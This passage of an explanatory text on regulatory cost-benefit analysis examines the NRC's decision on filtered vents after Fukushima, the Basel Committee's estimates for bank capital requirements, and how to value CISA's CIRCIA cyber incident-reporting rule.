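The filter therefore avoids about 85% of the offsite loss and 62% of the total. To get the benefit per reactor, the National Research Council multiplied the avoided loss by the accident frequency and by 17.6, which is the present value of $1 a year over a reactor's remaining 25 years at a 3% discount rate:

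$3.7 billion × 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 17.6 = $1.3 million

The council set this against a cost of $15 million. The staff's own summary gives somewhat higher figures for both. For all 31 reactors, the benefits have a present value of $52 million, or $1.7 million per reactor:

- $20 million for offsite property
- $12 million for onsite property
- $10 million for replacing the power of undamaged reactors at the same site
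- $9.2 million for the public's radiation dose
- $0.3 million for workers' radiation dose

The cost was $520 million to $670 million, or $17 million to $22 million per reactor, nearly all for the filters and their installation. Power Magazine reported some outside estimates of $30 million or more for the equipment alone.

The value of a life hardly affects this result. Using DOT's current $14.2 million instead of $3 million would raise the total benefit to about $88 million, only a sixth of the lowest cost. Even the staff's high estimate was only $230 million, and it used the 95th percentile of their risk results, a higher dollar value for radiation dose and more expensive replacement power. The priced benefits were small because the staff multiplied the losses from a fairly modest accident by a very low frequency.

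### The considerations in words

The NRC's "backfit" rule limits when the agency can make existing plants add equipment. Unless the change is needed for adequate protection, it must increase safety substantially and by enough to justify its cost. NRC staff conceded that filtered vents didn't meet this test on the benefits expressed in dollars alone, but argued that they did once unquantified benefits were included.

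The main one was defense in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent barriers, so that the public is still safe if one fails. At these plants the barriers aren't very independent. In one earlier study of a Mark I plant, the containment failed in about 75% of core damage accidents. Such plants look safe overall because they have many ways to cool the core, which makes core damage rare in the models. But a long loss of power, as at Fukushima, disables many of those cooling systems at once and leaves the weak containment as the last barrier.

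The staff also pointed to uncertainty. They had not modeled accidents involving several reactors at one site, as happened at Fukushima, and earthquake and flood records are too short to give reliable frequencies. Their list also included emergency planning, since a smaller release means fewer people have to leave home, and the fact that most countries with these containments had filters or planned to add them.

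Unlike NHTSA with its backup cameras, the staff calculated how much their unquantified benefits had to be worth, which was up to $630 million. They then recommended filters "based on the assignment of a high value to each of the qualitative benefits" without showing that those values could add up to $630 million. They ranked each benefit only as "lowest", "middle" or "highest" compared with the alternatives. Several of the benefits also overlap. Defense in depth, independence of barriers and protection against uncertainty all describe the advantage of having another barrier, so giving each one a high value may count that advantage three times.

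Opponents could fairly say that the staff had used qualitative arguments to justify a proposal that failed the monetary cost-benefit test by a factor of ten. Supporters thought the test itself was flawed. The National Research Council said it was not criticizing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, but it listed national economic disruption, anxiety and depression, and lost trust in government among the consequences that the commission's backfit analyses don't consider.

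### What the commission decided

In March 2013 the commissioners rejected the filter requirement. Only the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the staff's recommendation, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, which accused the majority of sacrificing public safety to save the industry money. The commission instead ordered vents that would work after a meltdown. It also told the staff to study filtering further as a possible rule and to write a paper on how the agency should use qualitative factors.

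The unfiltered vents' priced benefits also fell short of their costs. For all 31 reactors, the vents would cost $124 million to $205 million and yield about $24 million in priced benefits, or 12 to 19 cents per dollar of cost. The NRC lists the order for them, EA-13-109, among those it justified partly with qualitative arguments. The majority can't have objected to unpriced benefits as such, because it accepted them here, when costs exceeded priced benefits by $100 million to $181 million. It did not accept them for the filtered vents, where the gap was $468 million to $618 million.

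That position is defensible. Adding filters to the vents raised priced benefits by $28 million and installation costs by $380 million to $450 million, so the extra spending bought less than the spending on the vents themselves. But neither the commission nor its staff had an estimate of the unpriced benefits.

In December 2014 the NRC refused to reconsider (Beyond Nuclear 2014). In August 2015 it stopped work on the possible filtering rule and kept the 2013 order. A new staff analysis, SECY-15-0085, had found that the cancer risk to people near the plants was already far below the agency's safety goal, so a filter could hardly bring a "substantial" increase in safety. That goal is based on each person's risk of death from radiation. Evacuation lowers that risk, so an accident that empties a region for years can look mild by this measure.

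### What Fukushima cost

The National Research Council collected estimates of what the accident had cost by early 2014:

| Loss | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Compensation to evacuees and businesses | More than $50 billion |
| Decontamination off site | $25–51 billion |
| Clean-up of the plant | $20 billion |
| Extra fuel to replace nuclear power, over three years | $100 billion |
| Lost tourism, partly due to the earthquake and tsunami | $10 billion |

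The council concluded that the total could exceed $200 billion, about 33 times the $6 billion that NRC staff had estimated for Peach Bottom.

The model's contaminated area covered 354 square kilometers, more than half of the roughly 625 that Japan evacuated for the long term. But compensation and decontamination in Japan cost 40 to 53 times as much as the staff had allowed for land and property. Double counting and transfers could each explain only a small part of that difference. The Japanese figures may count some losses twice, since the same house can lead to both a compensation payment and a clean-up bill. Compensation is also a transfer from the plant's owner to the evacuees, although it is paid for real losses such as abandoned homes, closed businesses and years spent in temporary housing.

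The staff's model also left out the deaths that evacuation caused. Japan's Reconstruction Agency has counted more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths in Fukushima prefecture, a category that covers deaths from the strain of displacement or interrupted medical care. The accident didn't cause all of them, because some of the people had fled the earthquake or tsunami rather than the reactors. But at the NRC's $3 million per life, 2,300 deaths would come to $6.9 billion, more than the total cost of the modeled accident. The radiation dose in the model implies about 370 deaths or equivalent harm.

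The largest loss came from plants that had no accident, because Japan idled all its other reactors and bought gas and other fuels to replace them. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the cold killed more people than the accident did.

Such a shutdown is a government's choice, but if governments predictably react to an accident this way, a rule that prevents the accident also prevents the shutdown. An analyst should therefore count the avoided shutdown, weighted by its probability. The NRC's staff called the possibility "too speculative" for their main estimate, because the United States had never done it. But after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the plant's undamaged reactor stood idle for six years, and Germany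 closed eight reactors in 2011 because of the accident in Japan. Planning in advance how to keep safe reactors running might avoid the same loss for less money, so the analysis should compare the rule with that alternative.

### Changing the frequency or adding a shutdown

The staff did estimate the cost of a shutdown in a side calculation. If an accident closed all 31 reactors, the filters' benefit from avoiding replacement power costs would rise from $10 million to $28 million, or to $100 million at the highest power price. The next table combines these figures with other changes. To pass the cost-benefit test, the filters' total benefits would have to exceed their costs of $520 million to $670 million.

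| Assumption | Benefits of filters |
|---|---|
| Staff's main estimate | $52 million |
| All 31 reactors shut | $70 million |
| All 31 shut, highest power price | $142 million |
| All 104 American reactors of 2012 shut, highest power price | About $380 million |
| Accidents ten times as frequent | $520 million |
| Ten times as frequent, and all 31 shut | $700 million |

Even counting an avoided shutdown, the benefits fall short of the cost at the staff's prices for replacement power, but those prices look low. The highest, $56 million per reactor per year, is about $7 per megawatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. When gas is $3 per million Btu, a gas plant's fuel costs roughly $20 per megawatt-hour, about $13 more than a reactor's. At $13 per megawatt-hour, counting an avoided ten-year shutdown of all 104 reactors would raise the benefits to about $650 million, which is within the range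 of the cost.

The calculation also assumes that the filter prevents the shutdown. The staff gave unfiltered vents the same $28 million credit, so the credit supports installing some kind of vent but doesn't favor a filtered one. A filter would deserve more credit if the size of the release determines how a government reacts. Three Mile Island released very little, and no national shutdown followed.

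A higher accident frequency has a larger effect. At ten times the staff's figure, the filters break even at the lowest cost and fall $150 million short at the highest. The staff found that filters became marginally worthwhile at a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, 15 times their main estimate. The worldwide meltdown rate is close to that, at 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, based on five meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in about 14,500 reactor-years of commercial operation by 2011.

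The record probably overstates the risk at these 31 plants. Chernobyl had a very different design, one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, and the NRC had since ordered backup pumps and better vents. But the plants' own history, which includes no meltdowns, is too short to show whether the staff's frequency is right or ten times too low. If the 31 reactors had each run for 35 years, the chance of no meltdown would be 98% at the staff's frequency and 80% at ten times that.

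An analyst who is unsure which frequency is right can average the two, weighting each by its probability. A 10% chance of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a 90% chance of the staff's figure give an average of 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, which raises the benefits to about $125 million. For the benefits to reach $520 million, the analyst would have to give the higher frequency a 64% chance, which is hard to defend for plants with the new equipment.

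The size of the loss is a stronger argument for filters. Each $1 billion of loss that a filter would avoid in an accident is worth $352,000 per reactor (1 billion × 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 17.6). To cover its cost, a filter must avoid $48 billion to $63 billion per accident. That is 13 to 17 times what the staff counted, but only a quarter to a third of what Fukushima cost. If a filter avoids 62% of a large loss, as in the modeled accident, it breaks even when an American meltdown has a 37% to 49% chance of costing as much as Fukushima. If the loss excludes replacement fuel, which was about half the Japanese total, that chance must be about 76% at the lowest filter cost and close to 100% at the highest.

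The staff could have presented this argument instead of their list. Readers would still have to judge how an American accident would compare with the Japanese one, and whether a filter would prevent 62% of the damage. The 62% assumption is weaker, because a government might order an evacuation or a shutdown before it knew how well the filter had worked.

### When rare losses dominate the average

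All these calculations use expected value, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 50,000 chance of losing $200 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $4 million. The method works well when analysts know the probabilities, but its results become unstable when the largest losses are poorly understood and make up most of the sum.

Suppose every meltdown costs at least $6 billion, and the chance that it costs more than $x billion is (6/x)^α. The exponent α determines how fast large losses become rarer. At α = 1.5 the average loss is $18 billion, and at 1.1 it is $66 billion. At α = 1 there is no finite average, because losses ten times larger are only ten times rarer, so each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the average. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes become rarer this slowly. In practice losses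 have a limit, but the average then depends heavily on that limit. With α = 1 and a maximum of $200 billion, the average is $27 billion. A maximum of $2 trillion raises it to $41 billion. There have been too few accidents to tell which exponent or maximum is right.

Martin Weitzman made a more radical argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Analysts have to estimate how variable a risk is from limited data. Even if the risk follows a bell curve, not knowing the curve's width produces a fat-tailed distribution, because they have to allow for the possibility that the curve is very wide. Weitzman also assumed, as economists often do, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. In the worst outcomes, that value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of having a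 little more in those outcomes is infinite. This implies that society should give up almost everything today to protect itself.

Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". An analyst can avoid the infinity by setting a lower limit on consumption or an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be, so Weitzman didn't think society should spend everything. But he argued that the result then depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set, so a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the tail can give a false sense of accuracy.

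William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls to zero. People accept small risks of death every day for modest gains, so they don't behave as though the second condition were true. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck showed that once the value of an extra dollar has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Martin and Pindyck added in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that society faces many possible catastrophes and can't spend most of its income on each, so it has to consider them together.

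These objections succeed against the infinite version of the argument, and a reactor accident wouldn't meet that version's conditions anyway. A loss of $200 billion was a little over 1% of American output in 2012. Spread over the whole country, it would barely change the value of an extra dollar, so expected value is a good guide. (The limit matters much more for a threat to most of humanity, as some people believe advanced AI to be.) But the loss isn't spread evenly. Under one common assumption about how the value of money changes with income, a family's loss of half its consumption does twice as much harm as the same loss spread thinly over many similar families. Compensation reduces this extra harm by spreading the loss more widely.

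The remaining part of Weitzman's argument is useful for reactors. The staff's main estimate used one frequency and one moderate accident, and an average over the plausible range would have been higher. The staff also reported a 95th percentile, but it didn't account for accidents at several reactors or, in the main estimate, a national shutdown, because it came from the same models, which excluded them.

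### Changes to the commission's methods

Since 2012 the NRC has raised the dollar value it assigns to a person-rem of radiation dose from $2,000 to $5,200. The higher value would have increased the filters' benefits from $52 million to about $67 million. More importantly, the agency also began updating how it estimates the economic consequences of an accident.

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which may change future analyses further. It requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, and to reconsider its assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose.

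Dropping that assumption would reduce the priced health benefits of a filter, but even removing those benefits entirely would lower the total only from $52 million to about $42 million. The larger effect could be on evacuation. The staff noted in 2012 that most of the public's dose comes from people moving back to contaminated land, so the result depends on the dose at which a government lets them return. A higher limit would let more people stay or go home sooner, which would reduce property losses and deaths from displacement and so weaken the case for a filter. If small doses do cause cancer, a higher limit would also cause more radiation deaths, and the NRC would have to compare those with the deaths avoided by a shorter evacuation.

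## Bank capital: counting the losses of a financial crisis

Banking crises are much more common than reactor meltdowns. Researchers count 24 to 34 of them between 1985 and 2009 in the member countries of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international bank standards. With that many cases, analysts can estimate from history how often crises happen. The cost of a crisis is harder to estimate, because most of the loss falls outside the banks and may last for decades.

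A capital requirement makes a bank fund a minimum share of its loans and other assets with its shareholders' money instead of borrowed money. Losses come out of the shareholders' money first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it is unable to repay its depositors and lenders.

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed higher capital and liquidity requirements for banks and estimated their effects in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010). The main cost is that loans become more expensive, so firms invest less and the economy produces slightly less each year. The committee weighed this lost output against a smaller chance of a crisis.

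### Losses outside the bank

When a bank fails, its shareholders lose at most what they invested, but the damage can spread. The failed bank can't repay the other banks that lent to it. A bank in trouble also sells assets in a hurry, which lowers their price and weakens every bank that owns similar ones. If enough banks then stop lending, firms that never dealt with the failed bank cancel investments and lay off workers.

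Bank shareholders have a weak motive to prevent a crisis because most of the loss falls on other people, whereas the owners of chemical plants bear most of the damage from their own accidents. Government rescues weaken the shareholders' motive further. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, notes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015) that the government bailed out more than 700 American banks in the 2008 crisis, which may lead investors to expect the same next time.

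The committee therefore measured the loss across the whole economy, as the gap between what a country produced after a crisis and what it would have produced on its earlier trend. This measure rightly excludes bailout payments, which are transfers from taxpayers to a bank's owners and creditors. It also excludes harm that doesn't appear in output, such as the distress of losing a home.

### How capital lowers the chance of a crisis

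A country has a 3.6% to 5.2% chance of a financial crisis each year, depending on how researchers define a crisis. The average is about 4.5%, or one crisis every 20 to 25 years.

To estimate how capital changes that chance, the committee averaged the results of six models. Three compare countries' bank capital with their later crises from 1980 to 2008. Two treat the banking system as a portfolio of banks and use market prices to estimate how likely the banks are to fail together. The last, from the Bank of Canada, simulates a severe recession and tracks how losses spread from one bank to the next.

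Before the reforms, banks had capital of about 7% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. At that level, the annual chance of a crisis in the models is 4.6%, close to the historical average. Raising capital to 8% lowers the chance to 3.0%. Each further percentage point lowers it by less, because extra capital does little to protect a bank that is already far from insolvency.

These estimates are uncertain because most of the models assume that past relationships will continue. Banks might respond to a stricter rule by taking risks that regulators don't notice, and a given amount of capital would then prevent fewer crises.

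### How long the loss lasts

Published studies find that output typically falls by 9% or 10% in a crisis. But the total loss depends much more on how long output stays low.

Suppose a crisis leaves output 8% below its old trend in the first year, then 6%, 4% and 2%, and output is back on trend in the fifth. At the 5% discount rate the committee used, the losses add up to 19% of one year's output. Now suppose output is only 3% below trend but never catches up. At the same discount rate, a permanent loss has a present value of 21 times the annual amount, so this crisis costs 63% of one year's output.

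The Basel Committee arrived at the same two totals from the research. The median loss is 19% in studies that don't allow for a permanent effect, 158% in those that do, and 63% across all comparable studies. A loss of 158% is equivalent to output staying about 7.5% below trend forever.

The central calculation multiplies two numbers:

annual avoided loss = fall in the annual chance of a crisis × output lost in one crisis

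If a rule lowers the annual chance of a crisis by one percentage point, it avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × 63% = 0.63% of a year's output every year. For an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, about the size of the US economy, that is $189 billion. The same reduction is worth 0.19% of output, or $57 billion, if the economy recovers fully, and 1.58%, or $474 billion, using the highest of the three figures.

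The lowest figure is the least convincing, because the studies behind it assume recovery instead of testing for it. Studies that test for a permanent loss find one, and their smallest estimate is 42% of a year's output. The highest figure is also doubtful, because crises often follow booms that could not have lasted, and a trend drawn through the boom years exaggerates the later loss. When output stays low for decades, the cause may also be something else, such as slower productivity growth. The committee gave the 158% figure less weight for that reason. The middle figure seems the most reasonable, but it depends on the discount rate, and at 2.5% it would rise to 82%.

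### What extra capital costs

To estimate the cost, the committee first replaced some of a typical bank's long-term debt with shareholders' money, which is more expensive because shareholders had earned an average return of 14.8% a year. It then assumed that the bank would recover the whole difference from borrowers, which raises interest rates on loans by 0.13 percentage points for each extra point of capital. Finally, it put that increase into 13 models of the economy. In the typical result, each extra point of capital lowers annual output by 0.09%, with a range from 0.02% to 0.35%.

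The typical figure is probably too high. Investors in a safer bank should accept a lower return, and if shareholders required only 10%, loan rates would rise by about half as much. Banks could also cut their expenses instead of charging borrowers more.

The next table shows the costs and benefits together. All figures except the capital ratio and the chance of a crisis are percentages of annual output, relative to a capital ratio of 7%.

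| Capital ratio | Annual chance of a crisis | Cost | Net benefit if output recovers (19% loss) | Net benefit at the median (63% loss) | Net benefit if the permanent loss is large (158% loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| 9% | 1.9% | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 3.87 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 4.70 |
| 11% | 1.0% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.87 | 5.23 |
| 12% | 0.7% | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.94 | 5.54 |
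| 13% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.21 | 1.96 | 5.73 |
| 14% | 0.4% | 0.63 | 0.15 | 1.95 | 5.84 |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.90 |

At the median loss, raising capital from 7% to 8% avoids losses worth 0.96% of output a year, more than ten times the cost. The increase would break even if it prevented less than a tenth of the crises that the models predict it would prevent, or about a third of them if output recovers fully after a crisis. The cost exceeds the benefit only under an unlikely combination of assumptions, such as full recovery, which reduces the benefit to 0.29%, and the highest cost, 0.35%.

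The assumption about recovery has little effect on whether banks should hold more than 7% capital, but it largely determines how much more. Net benefits peak at 10% if output recovers and at 13% at the median loss, and they are still rising at 15% if the permanent loss is large. The committee warned against treating its results as a recommendation for any particular level.

### Effects the committee left out

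Banks with more capital might make crises milder as well as rarer. The committee had only ten crises to compare and found no statistically reliable effect on severity, so it counted no benefit from milder crises. It also left out the value of smaller ups and downs in normal years, and the premium people might pay to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. The historical losses may also understate future ones, because governments spent heavily to contain those crises.

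Other omissions make the rule look better than it is. The study compares two settled states of the economy, so it ignores the period when banks are still raising capital and may refuse loans to creditworthy customers. It also assumes that lending stays in regulated banks. If borrowers turn to lenders the rule doesn't cover, some of the risk moves to those lenders.

Angelini, Clerc and colleagues (2015), in *Basel III*, used a wide range of economic models and found that the reform's costs were considerably below existing estimates of its benefits. Those estimates come from the committee's 2010 study, so the result supports the committee's cost figures but doesn't independently confirm the losses avoided.

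### Should such estimates bind regulators?

American banking agencies adopted the higher capital requirements in 2013 without a formal cost-benefit analysis. Courts had struck down several Securities and Exchange Commission rules because they found the agency's economic analysis inadequate. Some members of Congress wanted to go further and make financial regulators quantify costs and benefits, and have courts enforce that requirement.

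Coates opposed this. He worked through six financial rules, including the capital requirements, and concluded that the numbers could only be "guesstimated". In the research that the Basel Committee surveyed, estimates of the average loss from a crisis range from 16% to 302% of a year's output. Estimates of how often crises occur also vary widely. One study counts about 160 crises where another counts 23 over the same period, and Britain's financial regulator put the annual chance of a crisis at 0.7% for Germany and 21.7% for the United Kingdom. The loss also depends on whether the government rescues banks, cuts interest rates or spends more, so forecasting it requires forecasting political decisions.

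Cochrane (2014) draws a similar contrast in *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*. Health and environmental rules deal with simple actions, such as releasing a pollutant, whereas the effects of a financial rule depend on how people, markets and politicians react.

Coates thinks cost-benefit analysis helps regulators organize their reasoning, and he supports attempts at quantification as long-term research. But he objects to courts enforcing cost-benefit analysis. When the plausible range is this wide, an agency can choose numbers that support what it already wanted to do, and the analysis then hides the agency's judgment instead of constraining it.

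The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl replied in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* (2015) that a regulator who sets a capital requirement makes these estimates anyway, at least implicitly. Suppose a regulator sets the requirement at 10%. On the Basel figures, raising it to 11% would lower the annual chance of a crisis by about 0.4 percentage points and cost 0.09% of output. Stopping at 10% makes sense only if a crisis costs less than about 23% of a year's output, so the regulator is in effect assuming that economies recover almost completely. If the regulator publishes that assumption, others can challenge it.

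Posner and Weyl also argue that "expert judgment", the usual alternative, relies on the same guesses without stating them and didn't prevent the 2008 crisis. They say uncertainty is a reason to pay for more research, and that finance should be easier to analyze than safety because most of its effects are already measured in money. The last claim is doubtful, because the Basel study's three loss figures are all in money, yet the highest is eight times the lowest. That ratio is larger than the one between the $3 million and $14.2 million that American agencies have used as the value of a statistical life.

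Posner and Weyl have the better argument about publishing the estimates, though. Coates could show how far the studies disagree because the committee had listed them and explained its assumptions. He also cites a spreadsheet error that went unnoticed for more than three years in influential work on public debt and growth by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The error is a reason not to trust such numbers too quickly, but other researchers found it because they had a calculation to check.

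Coates is more persuasive about the courts. A judge who accepted the 19% loss could find a 13% requirement excessive, while one who accepted 63% could find it ideal, and neither would have a legal reason to prefer one figure over the other. Posner and Weyl agree, with less confidence, that judicial enforcement is premature. They want the White House to train financial regulators and review their analyses first. The 2025 extension of OIRA's review to independent agencies was a step in that direction.

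### The 2026 proposal to lower requirements

On March 19, 2026, American regulators proposed reducing bank capital requirements. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports Federal Reserve staff estimates that requirements would fall by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek comments, with Michael Barr dissenting.

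The agencies want to support lending to households and businesses and give banks less reason to let it move to unregulated firms, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has sued, accusing Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to shape the rules. The Federal Reserve replied that the suit was premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026). On December 1, it was preparing to finalize them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

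The percentages show how much relief banks would get, but not whether the agencies put a dollar value on the lost benefit, which is the extra protection against crises that the higher requirements provide. The Basel Committee's method gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose banks now hold 12% capital, and a 4.8% cut lowers that to about 11.4% across the banking system. Suppose also that they already meet the study's separate standard for stable funding, which itself prevents some crises. Cheaper loans would then raise output by about 0.05% a year. At the median loss per crisis, the additional crises would lower output by about 0.07% a year, leaving a $30 trillion economy about $7 billion a year worse off. If output recovers fully after a crisis, they would lower it by only about 0.02%, and the same cut would leave the economy about $9 billion a year better off.

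These amounts are only illustrative, because the study defined capital differently from today's rules and banks usually hold more than the minimum. If banks started with 14% capital, the cut would also pass at the median loss, but only narrowly. The agencies' point about unregulated lenders could also change the result, because the cut would cause fewer additional crises than this calculation assumes if it brought risky lending back into supervised banks. The agencies would have to estimate how much lending would return.

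## Cyber incident reporting: valuing a rule that requires information

A rule that makes firms report cyberattacks avoids losses if others use the reports to stop later attacks. It does little for the firm that files the report, because the attack has already happened, whereas a capital requirement protects the bank that holds the capital. Laws that make AI developers report incidents rely on the same mechanism. To value such a rule, an agency has to estimate how often a report leads to action and how much harm the action prevents. In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, proposed a very broad reporting rule and did not put a dollar value on its benefits.

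### Who would report, and when

Congress ordered the rule in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). CISA's proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would require an organization to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The organization would also have to send updates as it learned more and keep related records for two years. An incident is "substantial" if, for example, it stops the organization from delivering its services or seriously affects the safety of its operations.

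CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations in 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care and finance. It would cover every organization in those sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet other criteria, such as handling sensitive defense information.

CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The target slipped to May 2026, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*, and then to September. CISA sent a final version to OIRA on October 1, 2026, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits* (2026). The rule should take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The figures below are for the proposal, and the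 final rule may differ because CISA has said it is considering comments that asked for a lighter burden.

### Most of the cost is not reporting

CISA put the total cost at $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033:

| Cost | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's own staff and technology | 1,175 | 45% |
| Covered organizations reading the rule | 502 | 19% |
| Other businesses checking whether it covers them | 432 | 16% |
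| Keeping records | 306 | 12% |
| Covered organizations' yearly review of the requirements | 122 | 5% |
| Filling in reports | 79 | 3% |
| Help desk calls and enforcement | 4 | 0.1% |

That is equivalent to $244.6 million a year at a 2% discount rate, or about $260 million at 7%. An incident report takes three hours and costs about $260 in staff time. The larger totals come from small costs to many businesses. For example, about 12.9 million businesses would each spend $34 on average to find out that the rule doesn't apply to them.

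CISA had to guess at many of these inputs, and it published its guesses and asked for better data. It assumed that 5% of covered organizations would report an incident each year, or 15,812 reports, with a range from 2% to 10%. It forecast ransom payments until 2033 by extending a straight line through the number of complaints to the FBI in 2021 (649) and 2022 (870) and assuming that every victim pays.

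### Benefits without a number

CISA described several ways in which reports could help but did not put a dollar value on any of them. The agency could spot a large campaign early and warn likely targets. Software companies could fix a flaw before more attackers used it, police could trace criminals, and everyone could spend security budgets on the threats that matter most.

The agency said it considered a break-even analysis, but it did not calculate one. It noted that its department had used the method for rules against terrorist attacks, which are far rarer than cyber incidents. It then asked the public what a substantial incident costs, how many happen each year and how much early warning helps.

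It did publish most of the figures needed for a break-even calculation. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied 1,893 incidents from 2012 to 2021 with known losses. The typical loss was about $266,000, the average was over $25 million, and one incident in twenty cost more than $52 million. The rule costs $244.6 million a year, so it breaks even if each year it prevents about 920 typical incidents, 10 average ones or 5 that cost $52 million each. The average is high because of a few enormous losses. The largest was $12 billion, about a quarter of the total for all 1,893 incidents.

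CISA suggested that $52 million might be the most representative cost per incident, because the rule covers only substantial incidents. But that can't be the average if CISA's forecast of reports is also right, because 15,812 incidents would then cost $822 billion a year, or almost 3% of US GDP. Either organizations will report far fewer incidents than CISA expects, or most of the incidents they report will cost far less than $52 million.

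### From a report to an avoided attack

To judge whether the rule could prevent enough attacks to break even, an analyst has to estimate what happens at each step between a report and an avoided loss. The next table shows an example with invented numbers, except for the first, which is close to CISA's forecast.

| Link | Assumption | Result each year |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Organizations report their incidents | 16,000 reports |
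| Analysis | 2% reveal a method of attack that CISA wouldn't otherwise have known about | 320 methods |
| Warning | Half of the warnings go out before attackers use the method again | 160 timely warnings |
| Further targets | Without a warning, each method would hit ten more organizations | 1,600 targets |
| Action | 20% of the targets protect themselves because of the warning | 320 protected targets |
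| Fewer attacks | The protection works half the time | 160 attacks prevented |

Preventing 160 attacks a year covers the rule's cost if each would have done about $1.5 million in damage. That figure is well above Cyentia's typical loss but far below its average. The avoided losses would therefore easily exceed the rule's cost if the 160 attacks were an average mix, but would fall short if most were typical attacks.

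Small changes in the four percentages also compound. If each were half as large, the rule would prevent only 10 attacks a year, and each attack would have to cost about $24 million for the rule to break even. The analyst must also leave out whatever CISA would have learned without the rule, since some victims already report voluntarily or to other agencies.

The chain leaves out arrests, safer software, and attacks that a warning limits but doesn't stop. But it shows which numbers an agency would need, and CISA could have published a version with ranges, as it did for costs.

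### Which links have evidence

The first link depends on whether organizations report. The Defense Department already requires its contractors to report cyber incidents, and CISA found that only about 0.7% of them do so in a year. At that rate, the new rule would bring in about 2,300 incident reports instead of 15,812, and in the example it would prevent 23 attacks instead of 160. The cost would fall much less. In CISA's low estimate, the number of reports of all kinds is 60% lower but the annual cost is only 8% lower, because CISA still has to build its systems and businesses still have to read the rule. The benefit might not fall in proportion either, since the first few reports of a new attack method are more useful than later ones.

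There is little evidence on the analysis of incident reports. In November 2026 CISA updated its voluntary reporting form to use a standard vocabulary for attackers' techniques, which should make related incidents easier to spot. Chris Butera, a senior official at the agency, told MeriTalk that "one organization's detection is another's protection". That is the agency's hope, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

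The best evidence concerns what organizations do after a warning. Bitsight, a security ratings company whose research CISA cites, found that organizations were about 4.7 times as likely to fix a software flaw quickly if CISA had issued an alert about it, and 2.7 times as likely if the flaw had sustained attention on social media. Part of the difference after CISA alerts may arise because the agency issues them about the most dangerous flaws, which organizations would hurry to fix anyway. The size of the gain also depends on how many organizations would have fixed the flaw quickly without an alert. If 5% would have, an alert raises the share to about 23%, a gain close to the 20% in the example. If only 1% would have, the gain is under 4 percentage points.

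Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* describes a letter in which 35 trade groups warned that AI systems are shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. If so, a report that arrives after 72 hours could be too late to help the first wave of other victims, though it might still help later ones.

On whether the protection works, CISA cites a Marsh McLennan analysis of insurance claims that ranked fixing software flaws, one of the least used precautions, among the most effective.

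Some studies measure a rule's overall effect on losses without estimating each step in between. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to tell customers about stolen data, and found that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6% on average. That is encouraging, but those laws work partly by embarrassing companies and by letting customers protect their own accounts. CIRCIA exempts reports from public disclosure, so it would have to work through CISA's warnings.

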